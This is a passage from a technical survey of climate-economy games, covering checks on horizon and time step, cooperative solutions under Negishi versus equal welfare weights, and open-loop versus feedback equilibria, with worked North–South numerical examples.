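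The gain from deviating can be small even when the error in the plan is larger, because welfare is nearly flat around its maximum. After the first round of simultaneous updating, North and South emit 6.50 in the first period, 7% more than in equilibrium, yet either could gain only 0.21, or 0.5% of its payoff, by switching to its best response. The modeller should therefore also check how far each best response lies from the current plan. The computed gain can depend on where the solver starts. In the glacier example with the threshold at 10, a solver that starts from 4 finds no gain, while one that starts anywhere above 6 reaches 10 and finds the better plan.

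The no-policy plan, the cooperative plan and a plan with full abatement are useful starting points because they lie far apart. If two runs end at different plans that both pass the deviation test, the game has more than one equilibrium, and the modeller has to report both or explain the choice of one.

**Horizon.** Cai and colleagues test the horizon by comparing 300 and 400 years. The example with North and South fails this test. Adding a third period lowers their first-period emissions from 6.10 to 4.15, because the example has no discounting and carbon never leaves the air. A lower discount rate requires a longer horizon. At 1.5% a year, utility 500 years ahead counts for 0.06% as much as utility today, but at 0.5% it counts for 8%. *Feedback, Dynamics, and Optimal Control in Climate Economics* therefore warns that a fixed horizon rules out very low discount rates.

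**Time step.** Cai and colleagues use one-year steps, Chen and Shi use five-year steps, and Aleshina and colleagues use ten-year steps. The length of the step affects how soon emissions cause damage. In Chen and Shi's equations, emissions raise the carbon in the air one step later and the temperature one step after that, so damage begins after ten years. The code for the 2016 version of DICE instead uses the next step's forcing to compute the next step's temperature, as *Feedback, Dynamics, and Optimal Control in Climate Economics* points out, which removes five years of delay. For a region with damages that grow by 2% a year and a discount rate of 4.5%, five more years of delay lower the social cost of carbon by about 11%.

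Changing the time step also means recalculating the coefficients that depend on it. For instance, the share of the air's warming that persists to the next step is $\phi_{11}=1-\Delta(\lambda+\gamma)/C_{AT}$, where $\Delta$ is the length of the step, $C_{AT}$ is the heat capacity of the air, and $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ are the rates at which the air loses heat to space and to the ocean. A modeller who halves $\Delta$ but keeps the old $\phi_{11}$ is simulating a climate with different physical properties.

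The abatement condition must hold with equality only while the control rate is between its limits. At a control rate of 1, the social cost plus any permit price may exceed the marginal cost but should never be below it.

Kinks in the results need not be errors. The permit price in Cai and colleagues' model bends in 2050 and 2060, when some regions reach zero emissions and so hit the upper limit on abatement. That limit is an assumption, and it differs between models. Cai and colleagues set it at 1, while Aleshina and colleagues set it at 1.2, which lets regions remove carbon from the air. If a region stays at its limit for decades, its emissions depend on the limit the modeller chose.

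The drop in Chen and Shi's control rates near the end of the horizon appears in their cooperative solution as well as in the equilibrium. Emissions in the last two steps raise the temperature only after the model has ended, so the best control rate in those steps is zero. Capital built in the last step has no value in the model either, so the best saving rate there is also zero. The deviation test can't detect this problem, because the plans are an equilibrium of a game in which nothing after 2620 counts.

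Modellers use remedies other than a longer horizon and a terminal value. The 2016 DICE code fixes the saving rate over the last ten steps near its long-run value, which stops the region from consuming its capital at the end. This does not correct abatement, which needs a value on the remaining carbon. For the cooperative problem, Chen and Shi also tried solving a shorter problem at every step and carrying out only its first decision, and the control rates no longer fell at the end. In a noncooperative game, this remedy changes the game, because regions that solve again at every step are no longer committed to their initial plans.

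## The cooperative solution used for comparison

Modellers compare the equilibrium with the cooperative solution, in which a single planner chooses every region's plan. This solution depends on how the planner weights the regions' welfare, and economists disagree about which weights to use.

### The planner's rule for cutting emissions

The cooperative solution uses the same version of RICE without trade as the derivation of each region's best plan. Each region still consumes and invests only its own output, but a planner, who puts weight $\psi_i$ on the welfare of region $i$, chooses all regions' emissions jointly.

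One more dollar in period $t$ raises region $i$'s welfare by its shadow price $\lambda_i(t)$, so the planner values that dollar at $\psi_i\lambda_i(t)$. Removing one more ton in region $i$ costs $\mathrm{MAC}_i$ dollars there. It also saves every region $j$ a loss of $\mathrm{SCC}_j$ dollars, its regional social cost of carbon. The planner keeps cutting until the two sides balance:

$$\psi_i\lambda_i(t)\,\mathrm{MAC}_i(t)=\sum_j \psi_j\lambda_j(t)\,\mathrm{SCC}_j(t)$$

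Now suppose the weights make a dollar worth the same to the planner in every region. The planner then has no reason to redistribute income, and the factors $\psi\lambda$ cancel:

$$\mathrm{MAC}_i(t)=\sum_j \mathrm{SCC}_j(t)$$

Eyckmans and Tulkens call this the Samuelson rule, after Paul Samuelson's 1954 condition for supplying a public good. A region acting alone sets $\mathrm{MAC}_i=\mathrm{SCC}_i$ and leaves out the other terms of the sum.

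The right-hand side is the same for every region, so all regions have the same carbon price, which minimizes the cost of the total emissions reduction. Regions still cut their emissions by different percentages. In the cooperative solution of Nordhaus and Yang, China removes 17% of its emissions in 2000 and Japan about 7%, because abatement is cheaper in China.

The planner's condition for investment differs from a single region's only in its carbon charge, which uses the damage to the whole world.

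### North and South choosing together

In the two-period game with damage in both periods, the regions are identical and payoffs are in the same units, so equal weights create no motive to redistribute. One more unit of carbon now counts twice, once for each region's damage. The conditions for North are

$$10-e_1=0.2S_1+0.2S_2,\qquad 10-e_2=0.2S_2$$

where the noncooperative conditions had 0.1 in place of 0.2. With both regions emitting the same amounts, $S_1=2e_1$ and $S_2=2e_1+2e_2$, so

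$$1.8e_1+0.4e_2=10,\qquad 0.4e_1+1.4e_2=10$$

The solution is $e_1=250/59$ and $e_2=350/59$.

| | Noncooperative | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions per region, period 1 | 6.10 | 4.24 |
| Emissions per region, period 2 | 7.32 | 5.93 |
| Final carbon stock | 26.83 | 20.34 |
| Carbon price, period 1 | 3.90 | 5.76 |
| Carbon price, period 2 | 2.68 | 4.07 |
| Benefit from emitting, per region | 88.79 | 75.12 |
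| Damage, per region | 43.43 | 24.27 |
| Payoff per region | 45.36 | 50.85 |

Each region gives up 13.67 of benefit and avoids 19.16 of damage, which raises its payoff by 12%.

### Why the price ratio is close to a region's share of damage

The ratio of a region's own carbon price to the planner's is $\mathrm{SCC}_i/\sum_j\mathrm{SCC}_j$. This ratio equals the region's share of the world's marginal damage if that share is the same at every date and all regions discount at the same rate. A region that bears a tenth of the marginal damage would then set a carbon price a tenth as high as the planner's.

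The ratio of a region's noncooperative carbon price to the cooperative price equals its share of damage only if both prices are calculated on the same carbon path. North bears half of all damage, yet its noncooperative price is 68% of the cooperative price in the first period and 66% in the second, because the carbon stock is larger without cooperation and, in this example, marginal damage rises with the stock. On the cooperative path, North's own social cost of carbon in the first period is 2.88, half the cooperative price of 5.76. The discrepancy is much smaller in a model with quadratic damage and logarithmic forcing.

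Growth also shifts the ratio. Suppose a region produces 10% of world output and grows by 3% a year while the rest of the world grows by 1.5%. A ton of carbon causes immediate and permanent warming, which takes the same share of output everywhere. If everyone discounts at 5%, the region bears 16% of the discounted damage because its share of output keeps rising. If each region instead discounts at its own rate, with logarithmic utility and all growth coming from output per person, the region bears 10%, because faster growth raises its discount rate by as much as it raises the growth rate of its damage.

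### Three ways to set the weights

The simplest choice is to weight everyone's welfare equally. Each region's welfare already accounts for its population, so the planner just adds up the regions' welfare. But a dollar adds more to the welfare of a poor person than of a rich one, so this planner wants to move income from rich regions to poor ones until consumption per person is the same everywhere. *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models* (Stanton, 2010) quotes the builders of a later version of RICE, who found that with equal weights, large amounts of capital flowed out of the richest region through a channel meant for small technology transfers.

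Takashi Negishi proved in 1960 that maximising a weighted sum of people's welfare can reproduce the outcome of competitive markets. The weights that do this, called Negishi weights, are inversely proportional to each person's marginal utility of income. To find them, a modeller starts with a guess, calculates how far each person's spending is from their budget, adjusts the weights to shrink the gaps, and repeats. Marginal utility falls as people get richer, so the rich get larger weights. With logarithmic utility, someone who consumes 50,000 dollars a year has ten times the weight of someone who consumes 5,000. With the elasticity of marginal utility of 1.5 used in the 2010 version of RICE, the ratio is about 32.

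Nordhaus and Yang first gave each region a single Negishi weight. With their caps on capital flows, this made carbon prices differ across regions, but they wanted equal prices because they assumed that regions could trade emission permits freely. They therefore reset each region's weight in every period to the inverse of its marginal utility of consumption in that period, and repeated the calculation until the weights converged. They kept the weights from the market solution in the other runs, so that a change in total welfare could not come from a change in the weights.

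Weighting regions by the inverse of marginal utility alone would also cancel the part of the discount rate that comes from economic growth. To keep that part, RICE-2010 multiplies every region's weight by a common factor, a capital-weighted average of the regions' own discount factors (Lang, 2025, *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*).

### When carbon prices are equal

Under the planner's rule, two regions have the same carbon price exactly when $\psi\lambda$ is equal in both. In Eyckmans and Tulkens's cooperative problem, the planner pools all regions' output and divides it freely, shifting consumption until $\psi\lambda$ is the same everywhere. Carbon prices are then equal whatever the weights, which determine only how much each region consumes. If regions can't transfer income to each other, carbon prices are equal only if the weights are chosen to equalise $\psi\lambda$.

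| Weights | Transfers between regions | Carbon prices |
|---|---|---|
| Any | Unlimited | Equal |
| Negishi, reset every period | None | Equal |
| Negishi, one per region | None | Equal in the period used to set the weights, then diverging if discount rates differ |
| Equal | None | Higher in richer regions |

*Climate Policy under Spatial Heat Transport* studies an intermediate case, in which the planner can move resources between the northern latitudes and the rest of the world only at a cost. Carbon taxes in this case are higher in the north.

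Equal weights can have a large effect. Suppose one more ton of carbon costs a rich region 40 dollars and a poor region 60, utility is logarithmic, consumption per person is 3.2 times as high in the rich region, and the poor region has 3.7 times as many people. The last two figures are Lang's estimates for the Global North and South. Suppose also that an economy twice as large can remove twice as much carbon at the same price. In the table, total abatement under Negishi weights is 100.

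| | Price in rich region | Price in poor region | Total abatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cooperation | 40 | 60 | 51 |
| Negishi weights | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Equal weights, one world price | 106 | 106 | 106 |
| Equal weights, separate prices | 232 | 73 | 146 |

When carbon prices can differ by region, the planner requires more abatement from the rich region because a dollar spent there reduces welfare less. The planner sets the prices so that abating the last ton reduces welfare by the same amount in every region.

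The small rise from 100 to 106 has a different cause. If one region could set a single price for the whole world, the poor region would choose 112 dollars and the rich region 86. Each price exceeds that region's own damage because a world price also makes the other region abate. Under assumptions like these, Lang shows that Negishi weights average the two preferred prices by output and equal weights do so approximately by population. He likens these to "one dollar, one vote" and "one person, one vote", respectively.

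Equal welfare weights raise a uniform carbon price only if poor regions prefer a higher price than rich regions do. If warming reduced output by half as large a share in the poor region as in the rich one, equal weights would lower the price by 17%. Lang finds that in RICE-2010 equal weights raise the uniform price in 2025 by about 15%. When prices can differ across regions, equal weights lower cumulative world emissions by 21%. Africa accounts for most of the rise in the uniform price because it has the highest marginal damage and the fastest population growth.

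### The dispute over Negishi weights

Stanton's main objection is that Negishi weights freeze the existing distribution of income. A planner who uses them treats a dollar lost in a poor country as no worse than a dollar lost in a rich one, which requires giving the welfare of rich people more weight. Stanton also finds the practice inconsistent, because the same models count a dollar as worth less to future people, who will be richer, but don't count it as worth more to poor people alive now. The lower value for future people is used to justify smaller emissions cuts today. Few users of the results know about this, since papers often describe the weights in technical terms such as equalising the shadow price of capital.

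Stanton suggests that modellers explain the weights openly, publish results with and without them, maximise money instead of utility, or use models that do not maximise welfare.

Nordhaus and Yang had anticipated part of this criticism. They chose weights that reproduce actual economic outcomes as the starting point for measuring what climate policy could improve, "not as a brief for the existing international distribution". Nordhaus later said, as quoted by Lang, that the maximisation is "purely algorithmic" when the distribution of wealth is ethically unacceptable. Stanton quotes other modellers who worried that without the weights climate change would be "drowned by the vastly larger problem of underdevelopment".

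Negishi weights are a good choice for comparison with a Nash equilibrium, because the aim is to measure how much the regions lose when each ignores the damage it does to the others. With equal weights and free transfers, most of the gain from cooperation could come from redistribution, which has nothing to do with carbon. The weights are much harder to defend when the cooperative carbon price is presented as the best policy for the world. Lang points out that the efficient amount of abatement depends on who has the income, because people's willingness to pay for a cooler climate changes with their wealth. A Negishi-weighted price is therefore efficient only for a world without transfers, and making transfers afterwards would change the efficient price.

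Resetting the weights in every period also creates an efficiency problem. *On Differentiated Carbon Prices and Discount Rates* (Anthoff, Dennig and Emmerling, 2021) considers a world with a fixed carbon budget in which obstacles to lending leave countries with different discount rates. A country that emits one ton more this year and one ton less next year gains this year's carbon price and loses next year's. It can profit from moving emissions between years unless its carbon price rises at its own discount rate. Efficient prices in two countries with different discount rates therefore can't stay equal. If one country discounts at 3.0% and another at 7.5%, and both start with the same price, the second country's price should be 3.6 times the first's after thirty years.

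Period-by-period weights hide this by making slow-growing regions less patient, and fast-growing regions more patient, than their own preferences imply. (The paper's abstract describes the opposite effect on fast-growing countries, but the formula for the weights supports the description in its introduction.) With a common discount rate of 5%, for example, $100 of damage fifty years from now is worth about $9 today in every region. Under the regions' own preferences, it would be worth $23 in a region that grows by 1% a year and less than $3 in one that grows by 4%.

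The distortion affects the comparison with the Nash equilibrium, in which each region uses its own discount rate. If the planner also chooses saving, part of the difference in capital between the two runs may come from the weights rather than from cooperation. Using one constant weight per region avoids this, but carbon prices then differ across regions. Anthoff and colleagues consider the inefficiency from equal carbon prices much smaller than the inefficiency from capital markets.

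### How much the weights matter for the two blocs

Chen and Shi asked how far the choice of weights changes the outcome. They divided their twelve regions into a developed bloc (the United States, the European Union, Japan and other high-income countries) and a developing bloc with the other eight. The planner maximised

$$p\,W_{\text{developed}}+(1-p)\,W_{\text{developing}}$$

where each $W$ is the sum of the welfare of the regions in that bloc. They solved this for 999 values of $p$ between 0.001 and 0.999. The solutions trace out a Pareto frontier, along which neither bloc can gain unless the other loses.

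Between the two extremes, the welfare of the developed bloc changed by 0.35% and that of the developing bloc by 0.56%. Warming in 2620, the last year of the model, was between 2.8 and 3.3 degrees. It was highest at $p=0.862$ and fell towards both ends, probably because a planner who puts almost all the weight on one bloc can make the other cut its emissions as far as possible while barely lowering the objective.

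Chen and Shi conclude that the weights do not drastically change either bloc's welfare. The frontier is narrow partly because the blocs cannot trade or transfer income, so the weights can only shift abatement costs and climate damage, which are a small part of output.

The percentages are a poor measure of how much people gain or lose, however, because utility has no natural unit or zero point. With $\alpha=1.5$ in Chen and Shi's utility function, a person's utility can never exceed 2. If the model measures consumption in thousands of dollars, a person who consumes 50,000 dollars a year has a utility of 1.72, and a 10% loss of consumption lowers it by only 0.9%. If the model uses millions of dollars, the same loss changes utility by 7%. With consumption in thousands, welfare changes of 0.35% and 0.56% would correspond to permanent losses of about 4% and 6.5% of consumption for people at this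 level. Losses of that size would matter in any negotiation, so the results would be easier to judge if Chen and Shi had converted them into consumption.

Bloc totals can also hide large differences between members, since the developing bloc includes both Russia and India. The temperature in 2620 is a poor guide to carbon prices in this century. Those prices depend heavily on $p$ because the planner's rule makes each bloc's price inversely proportional to its weight.

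The division between North and South can change a lot while the totals barely change. If the planner gives North a weight of 0.6 and South 0.4, South's carbon price is 1.5 times North's.

| | Equal weights | Weight 0.6 on North |
|---|---|---|
| North's emissions in the two periods | 4.24, 5.93 | 5.30, 6.68 |
| South's emissions in the two periods | 4.24, 5.93 | 2.95, 5.01 |
| Final carbon stock | 20.34 | 19.94 |
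| North's payoff | 50.85 | 60.14 |
| South's payoff | 50.85 | 39.44 |

The sum of the payoffs falls by only 2%, and the final stock is slightly lower, as it also is towards the ends of Chen and Shi's frontier. But South now gets less than the 45.36 it would get without cooperation, so it would refuse this plan unless North compensated it.

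## When regions can react: feedback equilibria

In a feedback equilibrium, also called a Markov perfect equilibrium, each region considers how its early emissions will change what other regions do later. The outcome can differ from the open-loop equilibrium even if nothing unexpected happens, and the difference measures how much the open-loop result depends on regions committing to their emissions paths in advance.

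### North and South, solved from the last period

Take the game with damage in both periods. A region gains $10e-e^2/2$ from emitting $e$ and loses $0.05S^2$ in each period, where $S$ is the carbon stock. To find the feedback equilibrium, start with the second period and treat the stock $S_1$ left by the first as given. Each region emits until its marginal benefit $10-e_2$ equals its marginal damage $0.1S_2$. With both regions doing so, $S_2=S_1+2e_2$, and each follows the rule

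$$e_2=\frac{10-0.1S_1}{1.2}=8.33-\frac{S_1}{12}$$

Now go back to the first period. If North emits one more unit, the stock rises by one and South later emits $1/12$ of a unit less. North also cuts its own later emissions by $1/12$, but this has no first-order effect on its payoff, because its second-period choice is already the best one. North's condition for the first period is therefore

$$10-e_1=0.1S_1+0.1S_2\left(1-\tfrac{1}{12}\right)$$

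The open-loop condition is the same without the $1/12$. A region that expects its neighbour to react counts only eleven twelfths of the later harm from its carbon, so it emits more early on. Solving the condition together with the rule gives the middle column of the table.

| | Open-loop | Feedback | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions per region, period 1 | 6.10 | 6.26 | 4.24 |
| Emissions per region, period 2 | 7.32 | 7.29 | 5.93 |
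| Final carbon stock | 26.83 | 27.10 | 20.34 |
| Carbon price, period 1 | 3.90 | 3.74 | 5.76 |
| Carbon price, period 2 | 2.68 | 2.71 | 4.07 |
| Payoff per region | 45.36 | 44.77 | 50.85 |

Each region emits more early to make the other cut later. Since both do it, neither gains an advantage, and they end up with more carbon and lower payoffs. Losing the ability to commit lowers each region's payoff by 0.59, compared with the 5.49 it already loses by not cooperating.

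### Time consistent but not subgame perfect

*Differential Climate Games with Heterogenous Players* (Boucekkine, Fabbri and colleagues, 2025) describes open-loop equilibria in climate games as time consistent but generally not subgame perfect. The game with damage in both periods shows how much the lack of subgame perfection matters.

The open-loop plans lead to a stock of 12.20 after the first period. Suppose that forest fires, or a region that broke its plan, have raised it to 14. The second-period rule then gives 7.17 instead of the planned 7.32. If both regions switch to 7.17, each gains 0.44 compared with staying at 7.32. If South stays at 7.32, North's best choice is 7.15, which gains it only 0.015. The open-loop plans are therefore not best responses from this stock, although a region gains little by deviating alone.

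The example also tests Nordhaus and Yang's comparison of their algorithm to backward induction. Their algorithm gives the open-loop plans, 6.10 for North and 7.32 for South, whereas backward induction gives 6.26 and 7.29. Both procedures give the same second-period choices from a given stock and differ only in the first period.

In the first RICE model, the two procedures might still have given similar numbers. With logarithmic forcing and Nordhaus and Yang's damage exponent of 1.5, and ignoring delays in the climate, the harm from one more ton of carbon peaks when atmospheric carbon reaches about 1.65 times its preindustrial level, then slowly falls. Regions in such a model react weakly to each other's carbon. Beyond the peak, they may even emit slightly more in response, which would give each region a reason to emit less early on.

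### What makes the two equilibria differ

Regions react to the carbon stock only if it changes the harm from the next unit emitted. Suppose each unit of carbon causes each region damage of 2 in every period, whatever the stock. A unit emitted in the first period then causes a region total damage of 4, and a unit emitted in the second causes 2, so the best emissions are 6 and 8 at any stock. The feedback rule is therefore constant, and the open-loop and feedback equilibria coincide.

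Boucekkine and colleagues use this property in a model of a global north and a global south that can differ in damage, patience and technology. Because damage is linear in the stock, they can replace each country's long-run problem with a separate problem for each date, in which each unit of emissions causes a known amount of future harm. The resulting open-loop equilibria are also Markov perfect. They call linear damage restrictive but reasonable for modest increases in greenhouse gases. It is a weaker approximation for the high-emission runs in which cooperation matters most. Hillebrand's damage function comes close to this case when utility is logarithmic, because each unit of carbon lowers output by the same fraction, so the logarithm of output falls in proportion to the stock.

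The number of players also matters. A common argument for open-loop solutions is that a small player changes the stock too little for others to notice and react. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine examined this argument in 1988 for dynamic games with many players. In climate games, whether the argument holds depends on what "many" means, as three versions of the two-period example show.

| World | Later cut by all others per extra early unit | World emissions in period 1, open-loop | World emissions in period 1, feedback |
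|---|---|---|---|
| North and South | 0.08 | 12.20 | 12.53 |
| North and South each split into six countries | 0.03 | 18.16 | 18.20 |
| Twelve regions, each like North | 0.50 | 19.87 | 35.29 |

Splitting the same world into more countries brings the open-loop and feedback equilibria closer together. Each country bears a small share of the damage, so it hardly cuts its emissions or adjusts them to the stock. Both equilibria therefore move towards the no-policy outcome of 20.

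The last row has twelve regions, each bearing as much damage as North did, so each reacts strongly. If one region emits an extra unit of carbon, the other eleven together cut half a unit. Each region therefore ignores half the later harm from its carbon, and first-period emissions are 78% higher than with commitment. Having twelve players is thus not enough to justify an open-loop solution. The justification depends on the players' combined reaction, which is weak in RICE because its damage and forcing functions keep the harm from an extra ton nearly constant.

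### Linear and nonlinear rules over an endless horizon

With only two periods, working backwards gives a single feedback equilibrium. When the game has no last period, there can be many, and some are better than the open-loop equilibrium.

*International aspects of pollution control* (van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw, 1992) compares governments that can commit in advance with governments that can't. Without commitment, governments charge less for emissions, clean up less and pollute more, as North and South do.

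In *International Pollution Control*, Dockner and Long (1991) model two identical countries in continuous time. At each moment a country gains $AE-E^2/2$ from emitting $E$ and loses $sP^2/2$ from the stock $P$. The stock grows with both countries' emissions and decays at rate $k$, and both countries discount at rate $r$. Each country sets its emissions as a function of the stock, $E(P)$.

Let $E'$ be the slope of the rule, meaning how much more a country emits when the stock is one unit higher. In a steady state, where the stock no longer changes, the conditions for a symmetric equilibrium reduce to

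$$A-E=\frac{sP}{r+k-E'}$$

The left-hand side is the marginal abatement cost and the right-hand side is the regional social cost of carbon. The slope $E'$ has the same effect as a change in the decay rate of carbon. If the neighbour emits less when the stock is higher, $E'$ is negative, which acts like faster decay and lowers the social cost. In an open-loop plan, emissions don't respond to the stock, so $E'=0$.

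A planner would count the damage to both countries, so the cooperative carbon price is $2sP/(r+k)$. For a feedback rule to produce the same price, its slope $E'$ must be $(r+k)/2$. Each country then emits more when the stock rises, which deters the other from adding to it. But the steady state is stable only if the two countries' extra emissions are smaller than the extra natural removal, which requires $E'<k/2$. With any positive discount rate, the slope needed for the cooperative price is too steep to meet this condition.

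Dockner and Long's range of stable steady states follows from this limit. Its lower end simplifies to

$$P_{\min}=\frac{2A(k+2r)}{k(k+2r)+4s}$$

and approaches the cooperative stock as $r$ goes to zero. For illustration, let $A=10$, $k=0.1$ and $s=0.01$. The long-run stocks are then:

| Solution | Discount rate 5% | Discount rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | 200 | 200 |
| Linear feedback rule | 94.6 | 83.2 |
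| Open-loop | 85.7 | 71.0 |
| Lowest stock under nonlinear rules | 66.7 | 46.2 |
| Cooperative | 54.5 | 43.1 |

De Zeeuw's review, *Dynamic games of international pollution control*, gives the same ordering, judging each equilibrium by its long-run stock. The open-loop equilibrium is better than the linear feedback equilibrium, but at least one nonlinear feedback equilibrium is better than both. A modeller who replaces an open-loop solution with a feedback solution therefore still has to choose among feedback rules, and that choice can matter more than whether regions commit in advance.

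### Can regions coordinate on a good rule?

Dockner and Long's nonlinear rules apply only to a limited range of stocks. If a country's deviation pushes the stock outside that range, the rules don't determine what happens next, so the country can't calculate its payoff from deviating. We therefore can't tell whether the rules are best responses.

Jaakkola and Wagener (2026), in *Markov-Perfect Equilibria in Differential Games*, close the gap by allowing rules that jump at certain stocks. They define the stock's path in a way that still works when the rules jump, so every combination of rules has a payoff. They find all the symmetric feedback equilibria of the van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw game that have finitely many jumps. In their parameterisation, only the linear rule, cut off at zero emissions, is continuous over all stocks. Among equilibria in which a small change in the stock never causes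 a sudden drop in welfare, the linear one gives the lowest welfare from every starting stock.

In the best equilibria, the countries hold the stock at a low level with net emissions of zero. If the stock rises slightly above this level, every country emits a little more and the stock drifts up to a much worse steady state. If it falls slightly below, they all emit much more until the stock returns to the low level. Each country keeps its emissions down because exceeding that level would lead to the worse steady state. Countries base their emissions only on the current stock, so they don't need a record of who broke an agreement.

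Jaakkola and Wagener calibrate the game to five identical major powers. Together these would emit 10 billion tons of carbon a year without climate policy, and the efficient carbon price today is 400 dollars per ton of carbon. The same parameters also determine the open-loop equilibrium. The first two columns show starting values and the third the long-run stock:

| Solution | Carbon price, dollars per ton | World emissions, billion tons a year | Long-run stock, billion tons |
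|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 400 | 4.1 | 1,000 |
| Open-loop | 113 | 8.3 | 3,600 |
| Linear feedback | 103 | 8.5 | 3,700 |
| No policy | 0 | 10.0 | 10,000 |

If countries use the linear rule, removing commitment lowers the starting carbon price by about 9%, which is minor next to the loss from not cooperating. But in this calibration the best feedback equilibria close between 50% and 100% of the welfare gap between the linear equilibrium and full cooperation. Jaakkola and Wagener conclude that climate negotiations are partly about agreeing on a good equilibrium, which would then enforce itself.

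This is an optimistic reading of a very simple model, in which the countries are identical, there is a single stock, and everyone sees exactly where the line is. With uncertain emissions data, countries could cross it by accident. They would then all prefer to go back and start again, which weakens the threat. Jaakkola and Wagener acknowledge that in all their equilibria, countries would want to renegotiate from some starting stocks.

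Bad equilibria also exist. If all other countries emit heavily whenever the stock is above some level, and no single country can bring the stock back down by itself, then emitting heavily is each country's best response. From a high starting stock, this coordination failure can be even worse than the linear equilibrium.

### Computing a feedback equilibrium

None of these formulas carries over to a model with capital, several carbon stores and sea level. There a modeller has to compute the rules numerically, working backwards as in the two-period example:

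1. Give each region a value for the final state, as a function of all the state variables.
2. Go to the year before and choose a large set of sample states. At each one, solve for actions that are best responses to each other, given next year's values.
3. Fit a smooth function through the resulting welfare levels, separately for each region.
4. Go back another year and repeat until the first year.

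Cai, Brock, Xepapadeas and Judd compute a feedback equilibrium between two regions in *Climate Policy under Spatial Heat Transport*. The North is the area above latitude 30°N, and the Tropic-South is the rest of the world. The model has eleven state variables: two capital stocks, three carbon stores, three temperatures, the sea level, the damage from a climate tipping point, and whether the tipping point has occurred. Each region chooses its consumption, emission control rate and adaptation spending every year for 300 years, starting in 2015. Finding the regions' best responses at one sample state requires solving six equations, or more when a control is at its limit.

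They fit polynomials through the sample states because a full grid would be far too large. For example, a polynomial of total degree four in ten variables has 1,001 coefficients, whereas one that allows degree four in each variable separately has almost ten million. They still needed the Blue Waters supercomputer.

They tested the method on a simpler game known to have three feedback equilibria, and it converged to one of them. The method can therefore find an equilibrium, but it doesn't show whether others exist. They suspect that their climate game has only one equilibrium but can't prove it.

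The initial carbon taxes below are in dollars per ton of carbon. The planner's figures come from a run without capital flows between regions, because the feedback run also excludes them.

| | North | Tropic-South |
|---|---|---|
| Planner, no tipping risk | 236 | 118 |
| Feedback, no tipping risk | 90 | 67 |
| Planner, with tipping risk | 540 | 275 |
| Feedback, with tipping risk | 185 | 152 |

Cai, Brock and their co-authors mostly compare the feedback taxes with those of a planner who can move capital between regions at some cost. With tipping risk, this planner sets taxes of 454 dollars in the North and 318 in the Tropic-South. Part of the gap in that comparison comes from capital flows. In either comparison, the feedback taxes are between about a third and three fifths of the planner's. Since the study has no open-loop run, it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the lack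 of commitment.

The run with tipping risk does show a response that an open-loop plan can't include. The chance of tipping depends on the North's temperature, so both regions set high taxes to delay it. If tipping happens anyway, taxes fall at once because there is no longer anything to delay, whereas a path fixed in 2015 has the same tax whether or not tipping has happened.

### Random temperature and a leader

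In some games with random shocks, a feedback Nash equilibrium may not exist. *Strategic interactions and uncertainty in decisions to curb greenhouse gas emissions* (Insley, Snoddon and Forsyth, 2018) models two large regions that benefit from their own emissions and suffer from a global temperature that fluctuates randomly around a trend set by the carbon stock. The shocks act directly on the temperature but not on the stock, and in this case standard mathematical results don't guarantee that an equilibrium exists.

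Insley and colleagues therefore solve a Stackelberg game, in which one region moves first at every decision date and the other responds. Such a game always has a solution. They can then check, at each combination of carbon and temperature, whether the solution is also a Nash equilibrium, or whether a Nash equilibrium is possible there.

When regions are identical, emissions are higher and welfare is lower than under a planner. Both the regions and the planner emit less when temperatures are more volatile. For important values of carbon and temperature, the planner cuts emissions by relatively more, so cooperation becomes more valuable. If one region suffers more damage, the other emits more over part of the range.

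When one region has stronger environmental preferences, the other sometimes emits more, but at high carbon stocks it may emit less. Rules that respond to the state can describe both patterns in one solution. The results depend heavily on the damage function. With the usual quadratic function, neither the regions nor the planner cuts emissions much, so Insley and colleagues favour an exponential one.

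### Re-solving an open-loop game as time passes

It takes much less computation to solve an open-loop game, carry out its first steps, observe what has happened, and solve it again from there. Yang took this approach in *Reevaluation and renegotiation of climate change coalitions* (2003) to study how climate coalitions renegotiate. His algorithm breaks a closed-loop strategy into a sequence of open-loop equilibria in RICE, so that regions can respond to shocks that a single plan does not account for.

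Re-solving the open-loop game each period need not produce a feedback equilibrium. Suppose North and South solve the game, emit 6.10 each, and solve again for the second period. If nothing unexpected happens, they emit 7.32 each, as planned. If a shock leaves the stock at 14, they emit 7.17 instead, as they would under the feedback rule. But in the first period they emit 6.10 rather than the feedback equilibrium's 6.26, because neither expected the other to revise its plan. Re-solving therefore handles shocks well but leaves out the incentive to influence the neighbour's later choices. That may be enough for a modeller who wants to know how plans change after a shock.

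Chen and Shi use a more short-sighted version in their twelve-region RICE game. Every five years, each region observes the current state and the controls that the other regions have just used. It assumes they will keep those controls unchanged for the next 25, 50 or 100 years, works out its own best plan for that period, and carries out only the first step. Chen and Shi call these receding horizon feedback decisions.

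The decisions depend on the current state, but they are not a feedback Nash equilibrium because each region optimises against a wrong forecast of the others' behaviour. In the two-period example, suppose both regions start at the cooperative level, as Chen and Shi's regions do, and emit 4.24. Each then expects the other to emit 4.24 again and chooses 7.94. If each had correctly anticipated the other's choice, both would have emitted 7.63 from the same stock.

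In Chen and Shi's results, the regions cut emissions less in the early steps than in the open-loop equilibrium, and warming is slightly higher. Shorter planning periods lead to more warming because each region ignores all damage after its plan ends. The difference from the open-loop run therefore combines the effects of wrong forecasts, short planning periods and the ability to react, so it can't be read as the effect of losing commitment alone. Control rates keep rising in the final steps of this run but fall towards the end of the open-loop run.

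Reinforcement learning, in which simulated agents improve their rules by trial and error, could in principle handle more states. In *Climate Surrogates for Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lassen, Agriesti and colleagues (2026) train either four identical regional agents or ten different ones in a climate-economy game whose economy is simpler than RICE's. They replace a climate simulator covering 40 gases with a neural network, which makes training more than 100 times faster. In the four-agent game, the agents learn the same policies with the network as with the simulator. This supports using the network in place of the simulator, but it doesn't establish that the policies form an equilibrium, because Lassen and colleagues report no test for profitable deviations.

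### Judging whether the commitment is acceptable

Modellers usually justify open-loop solutions by arguing that their models have too many state variables to solve for a feedback equilibrium, which is partly right. Cai and colleagues' permit-trading model has thirteen states, only two more than the two-region feedback model, and Chen and Shi's has seventeen. A polynomial of total degree four has 2,380 coefficients for thirteen variables and 5,985 for seventeen, and computing that many is far from impossible.

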